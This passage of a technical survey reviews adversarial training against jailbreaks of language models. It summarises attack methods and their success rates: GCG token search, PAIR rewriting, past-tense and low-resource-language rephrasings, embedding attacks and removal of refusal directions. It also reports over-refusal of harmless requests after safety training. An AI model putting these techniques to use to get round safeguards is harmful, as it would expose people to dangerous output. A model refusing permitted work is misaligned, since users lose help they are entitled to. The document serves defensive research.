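Deliberate attacks did reveal a difference. For the main comparison, contractors used the tool against all four classifiers, switching to a randomly assigned one each day without knowing which it was. They clocked in and out, and other contractors checked that the submitted snippets really were injurious. The researchers divided the total working time by the number of confirmed failures. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The average times in minutes, with 95% confidence ranges, were:

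| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Final classifier | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to break the classifier, both by hand and with the tool. But the tool offset most of that gain. Breaking the final classifier with it took 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for breaking the baseline by hand. Comparing two defences by attack time therefore makes sense only if the attackers have the same tools.

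Ziegler and colleagues also ran each classifier on the snippets that the others had missed. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that its predecessors had missed. The earlier classifiers usually also missed the snippets that the final one missed, which suggests that training had removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The remaining failures seemed milder as well. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier for the severity and clarity of the injury, without knowing which attack went with which classifier. The ratings tended to fall with more adversarial training. In the worst snippet that got past the baseline classifier, a character had lost his only hand, while the worst that got past the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had already died.

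With one rater and forty snippets, this is weak evidence, and severe failures certainly remained. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, describes one that a colleague found after publication. A man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, yet the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. Finding it took around 40 minutes. (The initials are those of Daniel M. Ziegler, the paper's lead author.)

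### The value of a doubling

Doubling the attacker's time is real progress. The classifier had become harder to break with attacks that were not in its training data, and it performed as well as before on ordinary stories. Casual attackers would notice the difference. If failures turn up at random with an average wait of $m$ minutes, the chance of finding none in $t$ minutes is

$$e^{-t/m}$$

Someone who searched for an hour without the tool would find no adversarial example about 5% of the time against the baseline classifier and about 26% of the time against the final one.

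The doubling hardly matters against a more persistent attacker. If a single failure is a catastrophe, both classifiers would almost certainly fail on the first day. Eight hours of unaided work would produce about 11 failures instead of 24, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 55,000.

If finding a failure were to take one person using the tool a working year of 2,000 hours, the time would have to rise from 26 minutes by a factor of about 4,600, or roughly twelve more doublings. The experiment doesn't indicate that the second doubling would be as easy to achieve as the first, and a group of attackers could divide the year of work among themselves.

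The number of minutes the contractors took shouldn't be read too literally. They could see the score change as they typed, and they could write the generator's sentence as well as the story before it, advantages that most real attackers lack. Buck Shlegeris, another of the paper's authors, points out in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt) that nobody gives real attackers a tool for lowering a classifier's score. On the other hand, the contractors relied on a handful of tactics and mostly found borderline injuries. The same cautions apply to the hours that testers now report for deployed models.

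### The authors' reassessment

Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. In the September 2022 reassessment, dmz wrote that the project "fell well short of that target" and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. But dmz did not think the project had shown that adversarial training cannot work, because poor training choices could also explain the results.

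One of those choices was to define the catastrophe as "injury", a category with many doubtful cases. Two labellers disagreed about 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets but 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, labellers of the test data also had no "Unsure" option, and many borderline attacks were counted as injuries. Some of the recorded failures therefore reflected disagreement about what counts as an injury. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* had presented the project as a test of whether an AI can learn the boundaries of a category from examples, which is harder when people disagree about those boundaries.

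The instructions made this worse by requiring contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they tended to write borderline cases. dmz thought it unsurprising that severe failures remained when the training data contained so few of them, and suggested rewarding contractors for severity instead.

Ziegler also told Filan that the definition should have had a safety margin. The researchers could have defined the true catastrophe narrowly, as an unmistakable injury, and trained the classifier to reject a much wider range of sentences. A test failure would then have been an unmistakable injury that the classifier missed despite the margin. For chemical weapons, the equivalent would be training a model to refuse a somewhat wider class of requests than the developer counts as catastrophic, which would cause some over-refusal.

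A clearer definition might not have been enough. dmz also blamed the size of the models, which "weren't smart enough" to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. In a follow-up test, the researchers raised the threshold from 0.2% to 50%, so that the classifier would reject only snippets it rated as more likely injurious than not. It then accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The classifier had learned to give such snippets only slightly higher scores, which were enough for rejection at the 0.2% threshold but not at 50%.

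This is a fair defence of the method, but a larger model would not settle the matter. In a comment under dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when told to work through the text step by step, but not when simply asked. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the snippet had been built to fool a different model. Finding out whether GPT-3 was more robust would require attacking it with the same tools. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but to leave researchers in "qualitatively the same situation".

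dmz had a further objection to the task. The classifier could fail simply because it did not understand a sentence, and a bigger model would fix many such mistakes without teaching anybody much about alignment. dmz preferred to study "competent catastrophes", which a model can cause only if it is capable. Giving someone a working weapon design is much closer to this than missing an injury in a story. A model with the knowledge to do it has a better chance of recognising what it is being asked for, at least if the attacker has not split the request into innocent-looking pieces.

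Even the doubling may be less general than it looks. dmz suspected that much of it came from the classifier learning signs of the contractors' attacks, such as the odd phrasing that repeated word swaps leave. The time also doubled for contractors working without the tool, so the classifier had learned more than how to recognize text made with the tool. But its training data also included handwritten attacks, and the experiment did not test a wholly unfamiliar style of attack.

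dmz's proposed remedy was to collect attacks in many small batches and retrain after each one. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which left contractors free to repeat a trick for as long as it worked.

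## Training against optimised attacks, and the gap left by a fixed training set

Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes, even with software help, to find each failure in the final classifier. Retraining after every small batch of attacks, as dmz suggested, would have been slow and expensive at that rate. Later researchers replaced the contractors with a program, which let them generate new attacks on the model at every training step. They also trained the language model itself to refuse, instead of training a separate filter.

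An automated attack can change the words of a prompt, the embeddings the model converts those words into, or the activations it computes from them in later layers. A real user can only change the words, but searching over words takes by far the most computation.

### Searching over words

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set of 510 harmful requests and a defense called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). While the model is being trained, R2D2 searches for attacks token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses a program called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens to make the opening of a harmful answer more likely. GCG chooses which swaps to try using the gradient, an estimate of how much each swap would change that probability.

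One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, training for 500 steps with eight new attacks per step would have taken one processor about 56 days. R2D2 avoids most of this work by keeping a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each step it picks eight, improves them with five rounds of search against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 steps it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

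GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose. Zou, Phan and colleagues later measured both attacks on the R2D2 model and on a related Mistral model with ordinary refusal training in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 88.7% against the ordinary model. For PAIR, the figures were 59.9% and 69.5%.

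R2D2 had also learned to react to the grammar of requests. Most of the harmful requests in its training set were commands. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it refused the command "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. It also refused harmful commands but complied when the same requests were phrased politely. The problem did not show up when Mazeika and colleagues tested the model's usefulness in general conversation, where it scored 6.0 out of 10 and a comparable model scored 6.5. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) gave it 40 harmless commands, and it carried out 30%.

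### Nudging numbers instead of words

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training, which attacks these numbers directly. Because the numbers can change gradually, the gradient shows which way to move them, and ten small steps are enough for an attack. The altered embeddings usually match no real word, so nobody could type the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to know whether resistance to such attacks would carry over to attacks made of words.

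For a harmful request $x$ with a stored harmful answer $y$, the attacker looks for the nudge $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely, without moving any token's embedding further than a set distance. The developer then changes the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise, on average over the training examples,

$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(s \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(u \mid b)}_{\text{ordinary behaviour}}$$

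The first term pushes the model away from the harmful answer, and the second pushes it towards a refusal, $s$. The third discourages blanket refusal, with $b$ an ordinary prompt and $u$ a good answer to it. R2D2's loss has the same three parts, with a slightly different formula for the first.

Cutting the probability of the harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the first term of the loss by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold cut. Without a limit, the model could keep lowering the loss by making a tiny probability even smaller, at the expense of its other behaviour. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which the first two terms have almost no effect.

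Their training needed about 299 times less computing than R2D2, and the resistance carried over to attacks made of words. The same fine-tuning without the nudges gave no improvement on the model where the researchers tried this. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why the resistance carries over. It proves an upper limit on the error under word-level attacks for a simplified kind of model called a linear transformer, and this limit falls as the nudges in training get larger. The proof does not extend to real language models, which are not linear.

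Estimates of how much protection the method gives vary widely between research groups. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 and 10% after continuous training. Dékány and colleagues found the reverse order for the publicly released models, with 7.5% after R2D2 and 42.5% after continuous training. Both groups used only 40 requests, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. PAIR's strength depends on which model rewrites the requests and how many attempts it gets, so success rates are safer to compare within one group's tests than across papers.

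Latent adversarial training moves the nudge deeper into the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers called activations to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, nudged the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and only at the positions of the user's prompt. They expected deeper layers to represent more abstract features, so that training there would do more to remove the machinery behind a harmful behaviour. (They also used the method on hidden triggers.)

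Sheshadri and colleagues combined these nudges with nudges to the embeddings and compared the result with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B. PAIR succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training, and GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was also lower, at 61.3% compared with 63.9%. In a parallel experiment on an older Llama model, this training took nine times as much computing as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. The researchers could still jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

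### Mixing the two, and a rival approach

Nudging embeddings takes little compute, but the results stay close to the prompts in the training set. Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, has a language model rephrase the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then nudges the embeddings of the rephrased version. By default, it does this for half of the training batches and nudges the embeddings of the original request in the rest.

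The researchers scored each model by the share of requests on which at least one of their attacks worked. For Llama3-8B, this worst-case rate fell from 90% to 25%, and adding some GCG attacks to the training lowered it to 15%. Training on rephrased requests and nudged requests separately gave 37.5%, so nudging the rephrased versions helped. Training cost about $8 without the GCG attacks and about $64 with them.

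MixAT also provides good evidence for generating attacks against the model as it trains. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the worst-case attack success rate for Llama3-8B was 52.5% instead of 25%.

Circuit breakers, the method that Zou and colleagues proposed, do without attacks in training altogether. The idea is to disrupt the model's internal state whenever it begins to produce harmful text, no matter which prompt led there. If $h_0$ is the original model's internal state and $h_\theta$ that of the model in training, the loss is

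$$c_1 \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(z),\, h_\theta(z))\big) + c_2\, \lVert h_0(b) - h_\theta(b) \rVert$$

Here $z$ is a harmful text and $b$ a harmless one. The cosine measures how closely the two states point in the same direction, so the first term turns the new state until it is at right angles to the old one that produced harm. The second term keeps the states for harmless text where they were. During training, the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ shift the emphasis from the first term to the second.

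Zou and colleagues argued that a developer then needs to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, not every input that might produce them. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate across ten tests, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of capability. A month later, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the embeddings, described in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. That attack requires access to the model's weights, but it showed that the training had not removed the model's ability to produce harmful text.

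### Simple rewordings that training missed

Some of the most damaging failures needed no search. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each. The success rate against GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 1% to 88%, and a single attempt succeeded for 57% of the requests. Against R2D2, which had been adversarially trained, the rate rose from 23% to 98%. Under a stricter judge, the rates reached only 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2, but the increases were still large.

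The future tense worked less well, at 61% for GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, or that their training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past.

Their comparison with GCG shows how a developer can block one attack and leave another open. They tested GCG strings that other researchers had prepared on a different model against two OpenAI models. According to the stricter judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for GPT-4o. Rephrasing requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o.

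Translation exposed a similar gap in GPT-4. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that harmful requests in English succeeded less than 1% of the time. Translating them into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, raised the success rate to nearly half, and an attacker who could choose among several such languages succeeded about 79% of the time. Requests in more widely used languages succeeded less than 15% of the time.

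Once developers know about such a gap, they can close it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals to past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that worked | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
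| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The refusals carried over to new past-tense requests, so the model had learned something more general than 50 answers. But the developer has to know about the past-tense gap before training against it, and patching every such gap one at a time could add a lot of over-refusal.

### Two errors in adversarial training

Hu and colleagues trace these failures to the training set. Their argument starts from the loss that a developer would ideally minimise, which they call the population robust risk:

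$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and harmful answers $y` as they occur in natural language. For each pair, $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss under the worst nudge $\delta$ to the prompt. Developers cannot compute this average, so they use a list of a few hundred or a few thousand examples instead.

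Adversarial training can fail in two ways. The attacker may not find the most damaging change to a given prompt, or the training set may poorly represent the prompts that lead to harmful answers. Earlier methods mainly addressed the first problem. Searching more thoroughly for harmful variations of a present-tense command does little to protect the model against a past-tense question if the training set contains nothing like it.

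Hu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of dangerous prompt. A GCG string exploits quirks of one model and often fails on others, while a natural rewording tends to work on many models because they learned from much the same text. The researchers tried attacks written for Llama3-8B on five other models, and the natural-looking prompts from their generator transferred far better than GCG strings.

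### Finding new prompts for a known answer

Distributional Adversarial Training uses a diffusion language model to add prompts to the training set. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it cannot easily work backwards from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill them in anywhere in the text, so it can take a harmful answer as fixed and generate prompts that might have led to it.

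For each of the 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training set, Hu and colleagues fixed the opening of a harmful answer and sampled 1,000 prompts from a diffusion model called LLaDA. They tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect, had a judge score the results, and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour. They then ran continuous adversarial training as before on the resulting 1,600 prompts. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they penalised the model for moving away from its original answers to harmless prompts.

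A theorem relates the risk on generated prompts, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$, to the population robust risk:

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The number $M$ is a limit on the size of the loss, which must always lie between $-M$ and $M$. The number $\varepsilon$ describes how far the generator's prompts may differ from natural ones:

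$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot \mid y),\ p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $q(\cdot \mid y)$ is the natural distribution of prompts that lead to the harmful answer $y$, and $p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid y)$ is the generator's distribution for the same answer. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common.

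For each harmful answer, replacing the natural prompts with generated ones changes the average loss by at most $2M$ times the distance between the two distributions. Averaging this bound over all the harmful answers proves the result.

Suppose that 10% of the natural prompts for each harmful answer are in the past tense, and that the generator never uses the past tense but otherwise matches the distribution of natural prompts. The distance is then 0.1. If the loss is 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise, $M$ is 1, and the two risks can differ by at most 0.2. A model that fails on every past-tense prompt and no others has a risk of 0 on the generated prompts and 0.1 on the natural ones, so the difference is within the limit.

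### What the bound leaves out

Both risks in the theorem average over the same harmful answers. The theorem accounts for error from a generator that misses some ways of asking for an answer, but not for error from harmful answers missing from the set. In practice, these answers come from a file covering 100 behaviours. The method therefore covers more new attacks but does not directly address new harms. In the tutoring example, it might find the Swahili version of a maths question, but nothing would lead it to produce a French translation exercise.

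*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) criticises latent adversarial training for covering too narrow a range of harmful behaviour, and proposes drawing out varied harmful responses without using a fixed answer as the target. But the process still begins with direct harmful requests, so somebody has to think of the harm first.

Averaging over natural prompts is also a weak standard for catastrophic compliance. In the past-tense example, the natural risk was only 0.1, but an attacker who discovers the weakness will use the past tense and succeed every time. Hu and colleagues concentrate on likely prompts because a training budget is limited. That makes sense against the jailbreaks most people will try, but less sense against a patient attacker looking for a rare one.

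The theorem's assumptions are also hard to check. Hu and colleagues assume a value of $\varepsilon$ rather than measuring it, which would require knowing the natural distribution of harmful prompts. They note that a developer could enforce the limit $M$ by clipping the loss, but in their experiments they removed the cut-offs that earlier continuous training had used, because the model became more robust without them. The theorem is best read as an argument for varied, realistic prompts, and how well the method works has to be judged from the experiments.

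### How far coverage helped

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set. These are the results for Llama3-8B, in percent:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random spelling changes | Repeating the request | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
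| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Diffusion prompts without nudges | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

The worst-case attack success rate was 77% to 94% with the earlier methods and 36% with the new one. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was 18% with the new method, 75% with MixAT and 93% with continuous training.

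The row without nudges supports the idea of two separate errors. Training only on the generated prompts protected the model against similar prompts but left it open to random spelling changes. Continuous training alone protected it against the spelling changes but not against prompts like the generated ones. The model resisted both kinds of attack only when the two methods were combined.

However, nearly all of the new method's lead comes from the diffusion prompts, an attack that closely resembles its own training data. Without that attack, the worst-case rate can be no higher than the sum of the other four attack columns, which is 18% for distributional training, 17% for continuous training and 10% for MixAT with GCG. The harmful requests in the test were different from those in training, so the model had not simply memorised them. But two models in the table had trained on diffusion prompts,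 while the attack was new to all the others. The comparison also includes no separate test of past-tense or translated requests, the failures that prompted the work.

Adding more prompts per behaviour helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion prompts on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in the model's willingness to answer harmless requests. (The main run gave slightly different results, with a success rate of 32%.) The prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests, compared with 22% for the 16 most effective and 54% for a single effective prompt.

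The training made both models refuse many more harmless requests. Before training, Llama3-8B answered 66% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that look dangerous. Afterwards it answered 46%. Continuous training had already lowered the share by as much, so the wider coverage caused no further loss on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 75% to 46%, compared with 54% after continuous training. Circuit breakers appear to avoid the problem, but their training data included XSTest. General knowledge hardly declined, with Llama's MMLU score unchanged at 64%, so a developer who looked only at such tests would have missed the increase in refusals.

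### Learning to turn back

Distributional training makes the prompts more varied, but it trains the model towards a stock refusal and penalises compliance only on one stored harmful answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the resulting Qwen model had learned little else. Its 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests included only 268 different ones, and a single answer made up 99.7% of the total. Other polite refusals had become less likely than before training. This explains why the model so rarely refused once the researchers had forced it to begin with a few compliant words.

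Their alternative, Adversarial Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the other copy, the teacher, receives the plain request together with the student's partial answer and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Because the teacher is given the undisguised request, it often favours words that lead back to a refusal. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including in the middle of a harmful answer.

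A second theorem describes what this can achieve. Let $r_S$ be the chance that the student, part-way through an answer, ends up refusing, and let $r_T$ be the teacher's chance from the same point. Then

$$|r_S - r_T| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the student's possible continuations differ from the teacher's. If $K$ is 0.02, the two chances are within 10 percentage points of each other. This is useful only if the teacher itself refuses. For Llama, the researchers made that more likely by telling the teacher that the request was harmful. The actual training also takes several shortcuts, so the theorem describes an idealised version.

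Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran five rounds of this training on Qwen2.5-14B and seven on Llama-3-8B, and retested the released distributional models alongside them:

| Model and training | At least one attack worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none added | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen, distributional | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen, self-distillation | 14% | 31% |
| Qwen, distributional then self-distillation | 1% | 35% |
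| Llama, none added | 100% | 80% |
| Llama, distributional | 47% | 42% |
| Llama, self-distillation | 8% | 44% |

The retest found higher worst-case attack success rates for distributional training than the original paper, which reported 18% for Qwen and 36% for Llama. Much of the difference comes from PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of requests for Qwen and 38% for Llama in the retest, compared with 0% and 8% in the original tests.

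Self-distillation had an advantage here because its training used PAIR, GCG, random spelling changes and diffusion prompts, the main attacks in the test. Distributional training did not use PAIR. The lower rates are good evidence that self-distillation works against known attacks when the requests are new, but they don't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar attack.

Qwen over-refused more after this training than after distributional training. It refused 68% of harmless questions containing a word with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill", compared with 8% before training. Some of these refusals were odd. When asked how to terminate a program, for example, it called the request inappropriate and then explained how to do it. Llama answered none of the harmless questions in XSTest after one round of training without the penalty for drifting on ordinary chat questions.

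### Building in spare refusals

Another recent approach concerns how a model represents refusal internally. Researchers can often find a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, for example by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. When they remove this direction, the model stops refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six kinds of jailbreak weakened this direction, by up to 83%. They compare this to a safety system that fails open, such as a door that is left unlocked when one part breaks.

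Their remedy is to teach the model several independent ways of refusing. In each round, they find the current refusal direction, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. After up to ten rounds, they restore all the directions and use the model normally. The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless prompts that help preserve ordinary behaviour. The harmful requests contain no jailbreaks, so the method does not depend on choosing the right attacks to train against.

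The backups worked on Llama3-8B, where removing all ten directions at once raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong instead removed only the latest direction in each training round, the model also appeared to learn several directions, but removing all ten then raised compliance to 97%, so those refusals still depended on one another.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.5% for continuous training and 2.1% for latent training. The difference from latent training was not statistically significant. These rates are averages over attacks, so they are not comparable with the worst-case rates of 36% and 14% in the other papers.

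The more convincing advantage of Coalson and Hong's method is that it refuses fewer harmless requests. They report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% after latent training, across everyday requests and XSTest combined. On XSTest alone, the averages were about 80% and 61%, although they had trained on 200 of its questions and tested on the remaining 50. Their method did badly against one attack on Gemma2-9B, which reverses the order of the words and still succeeded 21.5% of the time. Latent training had reduced that rate to zero.

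## Training an attacker model and a defender model together

GCG, embedding nudges and diffusion prompts each find attacks by a fixed procedure, and a defender trained on those attacks may learn to resist only that procedure. Co-training uses a second language model as the attacker and trains both models. Once the defender learns to refuse requests disguised in one way, the attacker no longer gets any reward for that disguise, and training pushes it towards others. Of the methods so far, this comes closest to training against an intelligent adversary.

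### One round of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both parts. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025. One round has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed, which is a plain request from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half the seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
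2. The attacker reasons in private and rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless request look suspicious.
3. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt, reasons in private and answers.
4. A judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. A program turns these labels into rewards for each role, and reinforcement learning updates the model before the next round.

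The defender's main reward has one part for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the possible outcomes are:

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

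The harmless prompts penalise blanket refusal. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always responds correctly averages 2. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. Without that bonus, it could turn every seed into a harmful request, and refusing everything would again be the best defence.

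### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the judge gives each answer a score $r$ between −1 and 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers. The attacker receives $-r$, and a bare refusal always scores 0. At any equilibrium,

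$$r\big(x, \pi_D^*(x)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

where $\pi_D^*(x)$ is the defender's answer to $x$.

The defender could always score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, which would push the defender's average below 0. The two strategies would therefore not be an equilibrium.

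This is a stronger guarantee than a low average, because it covers every prompt. However, "safe" here means safe according to the judge. The theorem also assumes the attacker can send any prompt, whereas in training it rewrites seeds from a fixed dataset, so its search starts from harms already listed. Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 74% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests before Self-RedTeam training and still complied with 37% afterwards.

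La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that an equilibrium can also contain a useless defender, one that always refuses. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer scores better than a refusal. The defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker cannot push the score of a defender that always refuses below 0, so neither benefits from changing its strategy. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with all the others, can be in equilibrium with the same attacker. Both defenders score 0 against this attacker, so the game's rewards don't favour the useful one.

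That proof applies to the simplified game in the theorem. In actual training, the harmless seeds break the tie, because a defender that always refuses loses points on them. How well this works depends on how closely the seeds resemble real users' harmless requests.

### One model or two

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one model for both roles. If attacker and defender share their weights $\theta$, a training step that improves the defence changes the attacker as well. For a small step of size $\eta$, the attacker's expected reward $J_A$ changes by about

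$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta J_A,\ \nabla_\theta J_D \big\rangle$$

where $J_D$ is the defender's expected reward and the brackets measure how far the two directions of improvement agree. The attacker therefore cannot adapt independently, and the two roles can settle into agreement with each other while stronger attacks remain undiscovered.

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the shared model and trains a small set of extra weights for each role. Its attackers had a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's in games between the two methods' attackers and defenders, and about 15% higher against the original Qwen model.

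Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained the attacker and defender as two separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked to play the attacker is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025.

AdvGame also rewards the attacker for getting a coherent answer of the wrong kind from the defender. This means compliance on a harmful seed and, on a harmless seed, a deflection, in which the defender avoids the request and offers related safe information. If the attacker instead received the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The judge picks the better of two answers, because model judges are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them.

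Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. The first five rows give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
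| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame had much lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam on every test except GCG, though it answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues had concentrated on attacks in readable language, and GCG's attacks are not readable. The model's general knowledge score on MMLU stayed at 71.8%.

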